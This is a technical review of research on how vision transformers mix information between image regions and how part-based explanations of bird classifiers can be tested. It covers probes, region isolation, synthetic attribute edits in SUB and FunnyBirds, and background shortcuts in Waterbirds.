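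In networks pretrained without labels, some mixing starts earlier. Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, studied the oversized background tokens in DINOv2's 24-layer ViT-L. These tokens began to attend strongly to the class token around layer 13. This attention peaked at 40% in layer 15, and the tokens grew sharply only after that. When Ma and colleagues blocked all attention from patches to the class token, the average size of the oversized tokens fell from 523 to 124, so this route was at least partly responsible for their growth. Tokens on the object shrank only from 57 to 51. With this route blocked, patches can still attend to each other directly, which is probably the more important way for information about a wing to reach the features at a beak.

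Extra register tokens don't fully solve the problem. *DINOv3* has them, but its patch tokens still grew more similar to the class token during training. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, found that in the larger DINOv2 models with registers, the attention maps look clean, but the class token gets most of its information from the registers and little from the patches on the map. The smaller models didn't have this problem.

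A patch token may also lose information about its own patch. Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, trained transformers with and without a patch-level objective that DINOv2 and DINOv3 use. In the two larger model sizes they tried, adding the objective made a patch's colours and textures harder to recover from the last layer with a linear decoder.

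### Predicting wing colour from the head

In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used attribute probes to measure how much the features at one part describe other parts. If the tokens on the head describe only the head, a probe trained on them should be much worse at predicting wing colour than one trained on the wing's tokens.

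To divide the birds into parts, they used a model from Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2024), in *PDiscoFormer*. PDiscoFormer is a species classifier that finds parts without part labels. It learns K vectors, one per part and shared by all species, plus one for the background. Each patch token z gets a weight for part k that grows as z gets closer to that part's vector p_k:

a_k = exp(−‖z − p_k‖²) / Σ_l exp(−‖z − p_l‖²).

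During training, random noise pushes these weights towards 0 or 1, and several penalties encourage smooth, distinct parts that stay in the same place on the bird when the picture is rotated or shifted. The model then averages the tokens of each part and applies the same linear classifier to every average. Its final species scores are the mean of the K sets of scores. With eight parts, it reached 88.8% accuracy on CUB. Training also drops whole parts at random, so that each part has to help identify the species. This favors a classifier that uses anything a part's tokens contain about the rest of the bird.

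For the probes, Aniraj and colleagues used only PDiscoFormer's division of the bird into parts. They merged CUB's 15 keypoints into seven regions (back, belly, breast, head, leg, tail and wing) and assigned 248 attributes to these regions. For every discovered part, they trained a linear classifier to predict all 248 attributes from that part's features. They evaluated each classifier by average precision, which is high when photographs with an attribute get higher scores than photographs without it.

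The *part specificity* of region g is

PS_g = (average precision from the parts that match g) − (average precision from the other parts),

where both terms are averages over g's attributes and the relevant parts. The final score is the mean over regions. For example, suppose the wing's features predict wing attributes with an average precision of 0.40, while the head's features get 0.38 and the tail's 0.36. The wing's specificity is then 0.40 − 0.37 = 0.03, so looking at the right part hardly helps.

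### Separating mixing from real correlations

Part specificity can be low even when the tokens aren't mixed, because the traits of real birds are correlated. A probe given only the head's pixels would predict wing colour fairly well.

Aniraj and colleagues controlled for this by computing the features in two ways. In late masking, the whole photograph goes through the network, and the mask then selects the tokens of one part. In early masking, the mask applies inside every attention step:

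softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M) V,

where M_ij is 0 if tokens i and j belong to the same part and −∞ otherwise. The softmax turns −∞ into a weight of exactly zero, so nothing passes between parts. Each part gets its own copy of the class token, which gathers information from that part alone. With early masking, the head can predict wing colour only through real correlations (or through the shape and position of the mask). If late masking gives a lower specificity, the difference is evidence of mixing.

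| Backbone | CUB, late masking | CUB, early masking | CelebA, late masking | CelebA, early masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| DINO | 0.036 | 0.056 | 0.021 | 0.260 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |
| CLIPpy | 0.027 | 0.057 | 0.037 | 0.261 |
| DenseSSL | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.036 | 0.257 |

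Early masking gave a higher specificity for every backbone, including CLIPpy and DenseSSL, which were designed to keep features more local. The average gap on CUB across these seven backbones is closer to twofold than to the roughly threefold gap that Aniraj and colleagues describe, and MAE's scores barely differ.

The gap is much larger on CelebA's faces, probably because facial attributes are less correlated than those of birds. Knowing that someone is wearing a hat is little help in predicting whether they are smiling, whereas a bird's head is a good guide to what its wings look like. With early masking, the CUB scores stay below 0.08, and correlation is the main remaining reason they are low. Mixing is therefore hard to detect on CUB, and the small gaps there probably understate how mixed the tokens are.

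The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Late masking averages patch tokens, while early masking uses a copy of the class token, and a frozen backbone has never processed a lone wing. Either difference could change the scores. But to produce this pattern, they would have to worsen the scores for the wrong parts more than for the right ones, and on CelebA the pattern is very strong.

Aniraj and colleagues also tested chest X-rays, where mixing could do harm. For example, a model might diagnose a collapsed lung from the drain that doctors inserted to treat it. Part specificity doesn't apply here because a finding such as fluid can appear in different places, so they took the part whose features gave each finding the highest score and checked whether it overlapped with the area radiologists had outlined. This is a lenient measure, since any overlap counts. For RAD-DINO, a transformer trained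 on chest X-rays, the overlap rate was 53% with late masking and 62% with early masking. For collapsed lungs it rose from 40% to 90%, but every score for that finding is a multiple of 10%, so the test set probably has only about ten cases.

### Encoding each region alone

The probes show that the features at a bird's head contain information about its wing, but a classifier might not use it. Tomczyk and colleagues tested whether existing part-based classifiers depend on such information. For each region that a model uses in its explanation, they ran only that region's patch tokens and the class and register tokens through every layer. They then applied the model's usual decision rule to the separately encoded regions. In a second version, they retrained the last four layers and the classifier under the same restriction.

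| Model | Original accuracy on CUB | Regions isolated | Isolated and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% |
| Non-parametric prototypes | 89.2% | 56.6% | 80.3% |
| SOP | 80.5% | 75.5% | 87.9% |

All of these models use transformer backbones, including this version of ProtoPNet. Unlike the others, SOP (sum-of-parts) already encodes groups of patches separately and adds up their scores. It lost only 5 points, so isolation doesn't severely hurt the performance of every classifier.

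The middle column shows the trained classifier's accuracy without exchange between regions, and the last column shows the accuracy of a classifier that has learned to work without it. With that second classifier, PDiscoFormer regained 29 of the 33 points it had lost. Its parts evidently contain nearly enough evidence to identify the species, but the original classifier wasn't using that evidence in a form that remains available when the regions are isolated. ProtoViT's accuracy fell almost to the 0.5% expected from guessing and recovered little.

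### Evidence that outlives its part

Tomczyk and colleagues also measured mixing by editing pixels. Let e_n(x) be the evidence a model credits to region n in photograph x. Let x_n be the photograph with all the other explained regions painted over, and x_−n the photograph with only region n painted over. They computed

cross-part conflation = Σ_n |e_n(x_n) − e_n(x)| / Σ_n |e_n(x)|,

retained evidence = Σ_n |e_n(x_−n)| / Σ_n |e_n(x)|.

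Suppose a model credits 4 units of evidence to the head and 2 to the wing. Painting over the wing lowers the head's score to 3, and painting over the head lowers the wing's to 1. These changes total 2 of the original 6 units, so conflation is 33%. Suppose also that the head still gets 3.5 units when it is itself painted over, and the wing still gets 1.5. Retained evidence is then 5/6, or 83%, even though the pixels that supposedly supplied it are gone.

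The next table gives both measures, using the mean colour as paint. It also includes the part-removal test, in which Tomczyk and colleagues compared the contribution a model assigns to each part with the actual effect of removing that part. A rank correlation of 1 means that the assigned contributions and the actual effects put the parts in the same order. The last column is the keypoint consistency score, the share of prototypes or parts that stay on the same part of the bird.

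| Model | Cross-part conflation | Retained evidence | Claimed against actual effect | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 49.0% | 83.7% | 0.17 | 2.5% |
| ProtoPFormer | 33.9% | 83.7% | 0.14 | 23.4% |
| ProtoViT | 9.8% | 82.5% | 0.11 | 30.0% |
| PDiscoFormer | 42.8% | 66.0% | 0.34 | 49.2% |
| Non-parametric prototypes | 20.7% | 85.6% | 0.23 | 63.0% |
| SOP | 1.7% | 11.6% | 0.04 | – |
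| IsoPartFormer | 0.0% | 5.9% | 0.94 | 67.8% |

Among the five part and prototype models above IsoPartFormer, Tomczyk and colleagues' own model, consistency ranges from 2.5% to 63.0%, and the correlation between the claimed and actual effects of removing a part never exceeds 0.34. The non-parametric prototypes are the most consistent of the five, although their correlation is lower than PDiscoFormer's. ProtoPNet has almost no consistent prototypes, but its correlation is slightly higher than ProtoViT's. A high consistency score is therefore poor evidence that a part's pixels matter as much as the explanation implies.

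A low conflation score can also be misleading. ProtoViT's explained regions cover only 16% of the picture, so painting over the other regions leaves most of the bird visible, which probably explains its low score of 9.8%. SOP's groups overlap almost completely, so removing the other groups removes few of a group's own pixels. SOP's claimed contributions also barely help predict the effect of removal.

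### Is isolation a fair test?

A network trained on whole photographs might fail on an isolated wing simply because it has never processed a fragment. Tomczyk and colleagues ran several controls for this. For most models, encoding the whole image as one "isolated" region reproduced the original accuracy, so the procedure itself does not lower their accuracy. For PDiscoFormer and the non-parametric prototypes, blocking attention between regions gave the same accuracy as deleting the other tokens.

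Another control partly supports the objection. When Tomczyk and colleagues merged the non-parametric model's regions into one, accuracy was 87.8%. It fell to 81.4% with two regions, 73.9% with three and 56.5% with the model's own five regions. But dividing the same patches into five compact chunks unrelated to the model's parts also lowered accuracy, to 64.3%, so some of the loss comes from cutting up the bird at all. They accept that the size of the drop doesn't measure the share of the decision that depends on mixing.

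Retraining answers the unfamiliarity objection better, and it reduces PDiscoFormer's accuracy loss to less than 4 points. A gap of 9 points remains for the non-parametric prototypes. Retraining all 12 layers instead of the last four lowered the prototype model's accuracy to 76.8%, because it overfitted the training photographs.

Isolation is also a harsher test for models with small regions, especially ProtoViT, because a few patches may contain a beak and little else. Tomczyk and colleagues checked this by giving ProtoViT the larger parts from IsoPartFormer. Its accuracy after retraining rose from 15.4% to 44.8%, so region size explains a good deal of the drop, but the model was still 38 points below its original accuracy. When they encoded all of ProtoViT's own regions together, without retraining, its accuracy was only 22.3%, so even the combined regions don't contain the information its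 decision depends on.

I am less convinced by Tomczyk and colleagues' conclusion that a larger backbone keeps its evidence about the species in background tokens. With a DINOv2 ViT-g, the non-parametric model classified 90.0% of a sample of photographs correctly from its background region alone, and only 9.3% from its foreground. But this test removed the foreground patches before the first layer, so no information from them could have reached the background tokens. Scenery can hardly identify 200 species of bird with 90% accuracy. It is more likely that this model's "background" includes much of the bird.

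The most serious objection is that context can be legitimate evidence. A brown patch might be a wing or a tail, and the rest of the bird shows which. The contrast between a white throat and a dark breast can't be seen from either part alone. A good classifier should use such information, but requiring the features at each part to describe only that part may discard it.

This is a reason to let a classifier use context, but not to attribute the result to the beak. It also doesn't justify the existing explanations, because the part-removal test allows context. A model passes if removing a part has about the effect given in its explanation, wherever the evidence came from. The models that mix information freely still scored at most 0.34.

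A model may also need context to find a part even when it doesn't need context to describe it. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025) made this argument for separating a bird from its background in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*. Their first network uses the whole picture to choose the relevant patches, and a second network classifies using only those patches. The choice has to be all-or-nothing, because a soft mask that gives the background a weight of 0.01 still passes some background information to the second network.

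### Two stages for every part

Aniraj and colleagues' 2026 paper extends this design from whole birds to parts. The first stage runs a frozen transformer on the full photograph and divides the bird into parts, much as PDiscoFormer does. The second stage is another transformer, which encodes each part separately with early masking. Every part then produces a score S_ck for each attribute c, and the model combines them as

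ŷ_c = Σ_k W_ck S_ck, where W_ck = exp(S_ck) / Σ_j exp(S_cj).

The part with the highest score for an attribute gets the most weight. If the wing and head are the only parts, and they score 3 and 1 for "black wing", the wing gets 88% of the weight.

When training uses hard (all-or-nothing) masks, the second stage can signal that a patch in the mask is unhelpful but not that a patch outside it would be useful, so parts can shrink but not grow. Aniraj and colleagues therefore used hard masks to compute the predictions and soft masks to compute the gradients.

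On CUB, this raised part specificity from 0.035 for the first stage alone to 0.056. The discovered parts also matched the annotated ones much better, with the adjusted Rand index, which is 100 for perfect agreement and about 0 for a random grouping, rising from 50.3 to 73.9. With soft masks throughout, the index fell to 42.0. When the second stage can't use information from outside a part, the mask has to cover the whole area that the attributes describe, whereas in a leaky model a small patch can be enough. On the chest X-rays, the overlap rate rose from 58% to 76%.

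The two-stage model takes about twice as long to run, processing 143 images per second instead of 310. The drop in accuracy varies by dataset. Average precision for the attributes fell from 34.7% to 34.2% on CUB but from 72.0% to 63.5% on CelebA, and a related measure fell from 87.6 to 81.0 on the X-rays.

Adding the two stages' scores gave the best results on all three datasets, including 88.4 on the X-rays. The combined score can't guarantee that the diagnosis comes from the right region, because the first stage's scores come from mixed features, though Aniraj and colleagues present it as a way to have both accuracy and that guarantee. A user who wants the guarantee has to accept the second stage's accuracy.

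### IsoPartFormer

Tomczyk and colleagues built isolation into a species classifier. IsoPartFormer first separates the bird from the background and divides it into six parts, without using part labels. Each part goes through the transformer alone, with its position shifted to the centre of the grid, and comes out as a vector f_k. To recover some of the context that isolation removes, the model also encodes every pair of parts together in the last few layers, which gives up to 15 more vectors f_uv. The score of species c is

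z_c = s Σ_k w_k (cos(f_k, P_ck) − 1) + (s′ / E) Σ_uv (cos(f_uv, Q_c,uv) − 1).

P and Q are the species' learned prototypes for parts and pairs, w_k is the share of the bird that part k covers, E is the number of pairs, and s and s′ are learned scales. A perfect match contributes 0, and any worse match contributes a negative number. To explain an answer, the model compares each term for the predicted species with that term's average for the next three species. If the head's term is −0.2 for the predicted species and averages −1.5 for the other three, the head adds 1.3 to the predicted species' lead.

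Context therefore still contributes, but in the explanation its contribution is attributed to a named pair of parts, such as the head and breast. In a version with a frozen backbone, the pairs raised accuracy from 89.2% to 90.0%, and by 2.9 points on the quarter of photographs where single parts were most ambiguous. Most of this gain seems to come from considering two parts jointly. When Tomczyk and colleagues stopped the two parts of a pair from attending to each other, the full model was just as accurate.

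The correlation of 0.94 in the part-removal test is high almost by construction, because the species score is a sum of separate terms and deleting a part's tokens deletes its terms. A fairer test compares the isolated model with the same model trained with full attention, using painted-over pixels for both. The correlation was 0.90 for the isolated model and 0.31 for the other. Since the parts and prototypes were set up in the same way, isolation must account for most of the difference.

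That comparison also suggests that ordinary fine-tuning makes mixing worse. An early version of the model with a frozen backbone had a conflation of 8.2% and a correlation of 0.53. The fine-tuned model had a conflation of 20.4% and a correlation of 0.31. Both used full attention.

Isolation lowers accuracy only slightly. With a ViT-g backbone, IsoPartFormer reached 91.9%, compared with 92.6% for the version with full attention. With a ViT-B backbone, the figures were 90.7% and 92.2%. The larger drawback is the extra computation. The ViT-g model needs 3.5 times as many operations as a plain classifier with the same backbone, and the ViT-B model needs about 33 times as many, because finding the bird and its parts still requires the larger networks.

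The explanations are also coarse. Six parts are too few to separate the beak from the rest of the head, and they match CUB's annotated parts only moderately well. Using ten parts improves the match but lowers accuracy to 91.1%. Isolation establishes which region the evidence came from, but not which property of that region mattered.

The guarantee has one more gap. The step that divides the bird into parts uses the whole photograph, so the outlines of the parts could in principle reveal the species. Tomczyk and colleagues tested this by filling every part with a flat colour, keeping only its shape and position. The isolated part terms then identified 0.7% of the birds, which is close to guessing, compared with 37.5% for the part terms of the version with full attention.

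Changes to the division are a bigger problem. When Tomczyk and colleagues painted over a part and let the model find the bird and its parts again, the correlation between claimed and actual effects fell from 0.93 to 0.62. They also replaced the background with one from another photograph. The isolated model's predictions never changed when the original division was kept, but they changed for 21.5% of the photographs when the model made a new division, slightly more than the 18.5% for the version with full attention. The predictions changed because the new background altered where the model cropped the picture and which patches it treated as bird.

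## Edited and synthetic birds

A concept model that recognises a Blue Jay from its wings can predict the crown colour usual for that species, and it then gives the same answer as a model that uses the crown itself. Because most birds of a species look alike, even checking the answers against flawless labels for each photograph would rarely distinguish the two models.

An edited image can distinguish a model that uses a jay's crown to identify the bird from one that doesn't. If someone turns the crown yellow and leaves the rest of the jay unchanged, only the first model's answer should change. Unlike suppressing a feature inside the network, editing the image doesn't require guessing what that feature means.

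Swapping a trait is also a fairer test than hiding it, because a hidden trait can sometimes be inferred from the rest of the bird. A birdwatcher who sees only a raven's head, for example, assumes that its wings are black. According to Saralajew and colleagues, Jeon and colleagues found that label-free concept models kept 87–90% of a concept's score after the relevant region was removed. Similar inference could explain that result, but it can't justify a model that predicts a blue crown when a yellow one is visible.

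### How SUB swaps one attribute

*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of such pictures made with the image generator FLUX. A prompt for a Blue Jay with a yellow crown tends to produce an ordinary Blue Jay, because the generator has learned the same association as the models under test. The paper's solution, tied diffusion guidance, generates two pictures together. One prompt is for a Blue Jay with a yellow crown and the other is for "a bird" with a yellow crown, which is easier to draw.

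Both pictures start from the same random noise, and the generator removes some of it at every step. Let ε_R be the noise it predicts for the jay and ε_G the noise it predicts for the guide bird. Wherever the two predictions are close, both pictures use the average, (ε_R + ε_G)/2. Elsewhere, each keeps its own. The share of the picture that is tied in this way depends on the time t, which runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (finished):

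η(t) = 1 if t > t_max,

η(t) = ((t − t_min) / (t_max − t_min))¹⁰ if t_min ≤ t ≤ t_max,

η(t) = 0 if t < t_min.

For colours and shapes, t_min is 0.2 and t_max is 0.9. The tied share is therefore 100% at the start, 35% at t = 0.83 and 0.1% at t = 0.55. The guide influences the early stages, and the jay's own prompt determines the later ones. Patterns need a longer tie (t_max is 0.6) and a suitable guide species, such as a Brown Thrasher for a spotted breast. Bader and colleagues discard the guide picture at the end.

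Much of the work was filtering. They kept the 33 species for which a classifier trained on CUB correctly identified all 20 unedited FLUX pictures, and the 45 attributes that a vision-language model, InternVL, could identify in real CUB photographs with at least 90% accuracy. For each of the 1,485 combinations, they generated 500 pictures, used InternVL to identify the attribute in each, and kept the 50 correctly identified pictures with the highest confidence. They dropped combinations with fewer than 50 correctly identified pictures, which left 831.

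Four volunteers then checked 40 pictures per attribute. Bader and colleagues removed attributes that were clearly present in less than 90% of the checked pictures. They also removed individual combinations of species and attribute that had changed too much or where the species already had the attribute. The final set has 768 combinations and 38,400 pictures.

SUB's labels are much cleaner than CUB's. For the 17 attributes that SUB shares with the usual list of 112, label accuracy was 98.9%, based on the volunteers' ratings. In CUB, the workers' answers for these attributes agreed with the species lists only 57.5% of the time. The 98.9% is probably slightly too high, since the same ratings were used in choosing which pictures to keep.

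### What the concept models reported

Bader and colleagues measured how often a model reported the new attribute and how often it stopped reporting the old one. The last column gives accuracy over all 112 attributes on real CUB test photographs. For people, it gives how often the workers' answers agreed with the species lists.

| Model and training labels | New attribute reported | Old attribute not reported | Accuracy on real photographs |
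|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM, species lists | 40.8% | 51.6% | 96.7% |
| Joint CBM, species lists | 34.3% | 54.0% | 96.9% |
| Separate model per attribute, species lists | 0.4% | 100.0% | 79.4% |
| CEM, species lists | 45.7% | 87.2% | 81.3% |
| Independent CBM, workers' answers | 32.8% | 73.6% | 85.3% |
| Joint CBM, workers' answers | 27.1% | 67.1% | 86.0% |
| People | 94.0% | 96.8% | 82.5% |

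The two CBMs with almost perfect scores on real photographs missed the new attribute in about 60% and 66% of cases. They also kept reporting the old attribute almost half the time. In one example, a CBM given an image of a Blue Jay with a yellow crown produced exactly the attribute list of an ordinary Blue Jay. People found the new attribute 94.0% of the time, even though they had to choose it from all the options in its group and the models only had to make a yes-or-no prediction.

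Bader and colleagues emphasise that every concept model did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. This is a poor baseline, because a model can fall below it just by rarely answering "yes". The separate models fell below it in this way, but still scored 79.4% on real photographs because most attributes are absent from most birds.

Adding the first two columns gives a better comparison. A model that predicted "yes" at random would total about 100%, regardless of how often it predicted "yes". The CBMs trained on species lists total 92% and 88%, so they predicted the old attribute more often than the new one, which is strong evidence that they were inferring attributes from the species. The CEM totals 133%, so it responded to many of the edits.

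The CEM's result is hard to generalise, however. It scored 81.3% on real photographs, barely better than the separate models, while the CEM that Saralajew and colleagues audited matched the species lists 94.9% of the time. Bader and colleagues may have tested a version that had learned the lists badly, which would make it worse on ordinary photographs but less likely to take attributes from them.

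Training on the workers' answers didn't help the models detect new attributes, but it made them less likely to predict old ones. Replacing the yes-or-no labels with the annotators' confidence sharply lowered detection, to between 6% and 13%.

### Vision-language models

Models such as CLIP were never trained on CUB's species lists, so they can't have memorised them. Bader and colleagues tested six such models, including two versions of CLIP with ViT image networks. Each model compared the picture with every attribute in a group, such as all the crown colours, and with "none". The closest match counted as its answer. Random guessing would pick the new attribute 9.3% of the time.

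The best model, EVA-CLIP, found it 46.8% of the time, and the others 39% to 46%. This is about five times the rate expected from guessing, although it looks similar to the CEM's 45.7%. People scored 92.4% under the same rules.

Depending on the model, 18% to 27% of the answers named the old attribute, two to three times as many as guessing would produce. This is probably partly because captions teach these models what a Blue Jay looks like. But the models also recognized bird attributes poorly in general. Their accuracy on real CUB photographs was 79% to 80%, where guessing would give 74.6%. Many of their errors on SUB may therefore come from poor recognition of attributes rather than a preference for the species' usual ones.

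The choice of pictures should have favoured these models, because InternVL had selected the ones in which it recognised the new attribute most easily.

### Are the pictures too strange?

A concept model trained on photographs might fail on SUB simply because the pictures are synthetic. There is some evidence against this, since a classifier trained on CUB recognised every unedited FLUX picture of the 33 species, so the pictures contain enough familiar detail for at least one network. But Bader and colleagues chose these species because the classifier recognised them, and the classifier wasn't one of the concept models.

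The edits can also change more than they should. The volunteers could still recognise 27 of the 33 species in more than half of their edited pictures, but only ten in more than 90%. Bader and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter much as long as the new attribute is visible. That is reasonable for testing whether a model can see a yellow crown, but less convincing for testing whether the model missed the crown because it recognised a Blue Jay.

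A direct control would be to run the same concept models on unedited FLUX pictures of the 33 species. If the models predicted the blue crown correctly in those pictures but missed the yellow one after the edit, the synthetic style couldn't explain the difference. Bader and colleagues report scores for real photographs and edited pictures, but not for unedited FLUX pictures.

*What You See Is What You Certify* (2026) used SUB to test models that predict attributes from each body region separately. It counted how often a model scored an attribute's new value above the value the species usually has. These models did so in 71.9% of pictures for attributes outside the head, but in only 33.2% for head attributes, compared with 57.3% for a model called APN-lite. As a control, the paper also tested APN-lite on real photographs of the same species, where the usual value was normally correct. APN-lite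 still scored the unusual value higher in 31.6% of them, so some of its apparent success on SUB would have happened without any edit.

The weak result for the head also shows that isolating a part excludes evidence from other regions but doesn't remove correlations between traits within the same region. A single reader predicted 112 attributes from the head region. It couldn't use the wing to infer the crown's colour, but it could still recognise the species from the bill and face.

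SUB tests models already trained on CUB, so it can't easily show whether a failure comes from the labels or from the model's design. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, instead generate whole datasets for concept models. The researcher chooses the concepts and sets the annotation quality, and can vary one while holding the other fixed.

### Birds with removable parts

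Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, gave up realism for full control of the picture. They designed 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings, which fit on one neutral body in 2,592 combinations. They chose 50 of these at random as the species. Software draws each bird from a random angle, under random lighting and with random objects behind it. The dataset has 50,000 training pictures and 500 test pictures. A human expert identified 97.4% of the test birds.

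Because the birds are computer models, the software can redraw the same scene without the beak. The result is a bird with no beak, whereas covering the beak in a photograph would leave a grey hole. Hesse and colleagues also removed random parts from half of the training pictures, so that pictures with missing parts would resemble the training data. When the remaining parts fit several species, the training label divides the probability equally among them.

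The true importance of part k in picture x is then the drop in the species' score when the part disappears:

I_k = f(x) − f(x without part k).

A heat map's importance for the part is the total weight it places there. The correctness score compares the two orderings with Spearman's rank correlation ρ, averaged over the test pictures:

correctness = ½ + ½ · average ρ.

Suppose removing the beak, wings, tail, feet and eyes lowers the score by 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0.5. If a heat map ranks the wings first, then the beak, tail, eyes and feet, every part except the tail is one place off. This gives ρ = 1 − 6 × 4 / (5 × 24) = 0.8 and a correctness of 0.9. Random orderings would have an average correctness of 0.5.

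The completeness score measures whether the parts an explanation marks as important are enough to preserve the answer, whether removing them changes it, and whether the explanation leaves out parts that make little difference. The contrastivity score uses two other species, each of which shares a different pair of parts with the bird. The explanation for each species should put more weight on the parts it shares with the bird.

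Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method, nine of which are shown in the table. Integrated gradients adds up gradients as a blank image gradually turns into the real one, and RISE hides random areas of the image and records how the score changes.

| Network and method | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, Chefer and colleagues' method | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
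| ViT-B/16, integrated gradients | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| ViT-B/16, RISE | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| ViT-B/16, rollout | 0.81 | 0.76 | – | 0.52 |
| VGG-16, Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| BagNet, its own map | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| ResNet-50, ProtoPNet | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

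BagNet did best overall. Its class score is a sum over small patches, so a heat map comes close to describing its whole computation. Among the transformer methods, Chefer and colleagues' had the highest mean. Rollout's mean is low only because it can't produce a separate map for each species and so scores zero for contrastivity. It ordered the parts slightly better than Chefer and colleagues' method, so it is still a reasonable guide to which parts mattered if the user doesn't need to compare species.

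Grad-CAM's results depend heavily on the network. On the ViT, its contrastivity was 0.48, about what guessing would give. This fits the finding that methods designed for convolutional networks can behave very differently on transformers.

No method ordered the parts reliably. The highest correctness score, 0.79, corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.58. ProtoPNet scored 0.24, which corresponds to −0.52, so it tended to give more weight to less important parts. Hesse and colleagues warn against comparing different kinds of explanation too closely, and converting ProtoPNet's rectangles into part scores may have lowered its score.

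Their other checks on ProtoPNet don't depend on this conversion. Of 1,000 matched patches, only 510 shared any part with the prototype's patch. Some 26.3% touched no removable part of the bird, and 18.5% contained four or five parts, which makes "this looks like that" hard to interpret.

Small differences between scores in the table may only reflect variation between training runs. When Hesse and colleagues trained the ViT a second time, the mean score changed by 0.035 for integrated gradients and by 0.039 for a simpler gradient method.

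### What a cartoon leaves out

FunnyBirds removes the correlations that make CUB difficult to interpret. Its species are random combinations of parts, so the beak is much less predictive of the tail than in real birds. This is good for measuring a part's effect, but a method can do well on FunnyBirds without handling the main problem on CUB, which is that the head predicts almost everything else about the bird.

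FunnyBirds species also differ more coarsely than real ones, by whole parts with distinct shapes or colours, while two sparrows may differ by a faint stripe. Removing a beak shows whether the beak mattered, but not whether its colour or its shape did. A SUB picture can show a crown in a different colour with its shape unchanged.

Even when a part is removed perfectly, the change in score doesn't fully measure its importance. If the beak and the tail are each enough to identify the species, removing either one might hardly change the score, although the network uses both. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats each part separately, and argue that heat maps make the same simplification.

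The networks trained on FunnyBirds are also unusual because they saw cartoons with missing parts during training and learned to classify birds from the parts that remained. A network trained on CUB has mostly seen complete birds, so a method that describes a FunnyBirds network accurately could do worse on a CUB network. Hesse and colleagues tried real backgrounds and textured parts and found that their results barely changed, which suggests that the drawing style matters little. They still recommend using FunnyBirds alongside tests on natural photographs.

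### New backgrounds for real birds

A simpler edit keeps the real bird and changes the background. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Koh and colleagues used CUB's outlines to cut out the birds and paste them onto photographs from Places, a collection of scenes. In the resulting dataset, Waterbirds, a model only has to distinguish waterbirds, such as gulls and ducks, from landbirds. The water backgrounds show oceans or lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest.

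In training, 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background. In the test set, half do. *Mind the GAP* (2024) gives the numbers:

| Group | Training pictures | Test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |

A classifier that used only the background would be right for 95% of the training pictures and 50% of the test pictures, and wrong for every waterbird on land. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and got 97.3% average accuracy but only 60.0% in the worst of the four groups. The average is high despite this because they weight each group by its share of the training set.

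Vision transformers can have the same weakness, depending on their pretraining. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022) got 89.3% accuracy in the worst group with a ViT-B/16 pretrained on 12.8 million images. DeiT-B/16, which has the same architecture but was pretrained on 1.3 million images with different augmentations, got 44.6%. They also pasted each CUB bird onto both kinds of background. When the ViT-B/16 classified one version correctly, it gave the other version the same label 93.9% of the time, compared with 71.9% for DeiT-B/16.

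Unlike ordinary CUB photographs, these results provide independent evidence of how much a model relies on the background. A faithful heat map should put more weight on the background for DeiT-B/16 than for the ViT-B/16. Ghosal and colleagues show examples in which the most attended patches fall on beaks and claws, but a few such pictures can't establish that a model attends most to what it relies on most.

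Sagawa and colleagues' models allow an even closer comparison because they share an architecture, ResNet-50, and were trained on the same pictures. With strong regularisation, ordinary training gave 21.3% accuracy in the worst group, while training to minimise the worst group's loss gave 84.6%. An explanation method that produced similar maps for both models would be missing a large difference.

This also changes how to interpret a score that measures the share of a map that falls on the bird. *AIM* (2025) computes such a score from CUB's outlines, and uses versions of Waterbirds that include one where every training background matches the bird. If a model relies on the background, a faithful map should score badly because it highlights the background.

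Waterbirds is an easy case because the user already knows to look at the water. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to rely on planted signals and tested whether explanations would reveal those signals to someone who didn't know what to look for. Heat maps, concept-based explanations and lists of influential training examples were ineffective, especially for signals that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Heat maps also raised false alarms about models that didn't use the signal. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) similarly criticises most such analyses for examining maps one picture at a time and assuming that people can see the cue.

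### When the concept list has no word for the background

Koh and colleagues made a harder version, TravelingBirds, which keeps all 200 species. They gave each species its own randomly chosen type of scene in training, then shuffled the assignments for the test set. Robins might appear against the sky in training and on grassy plains in the test.

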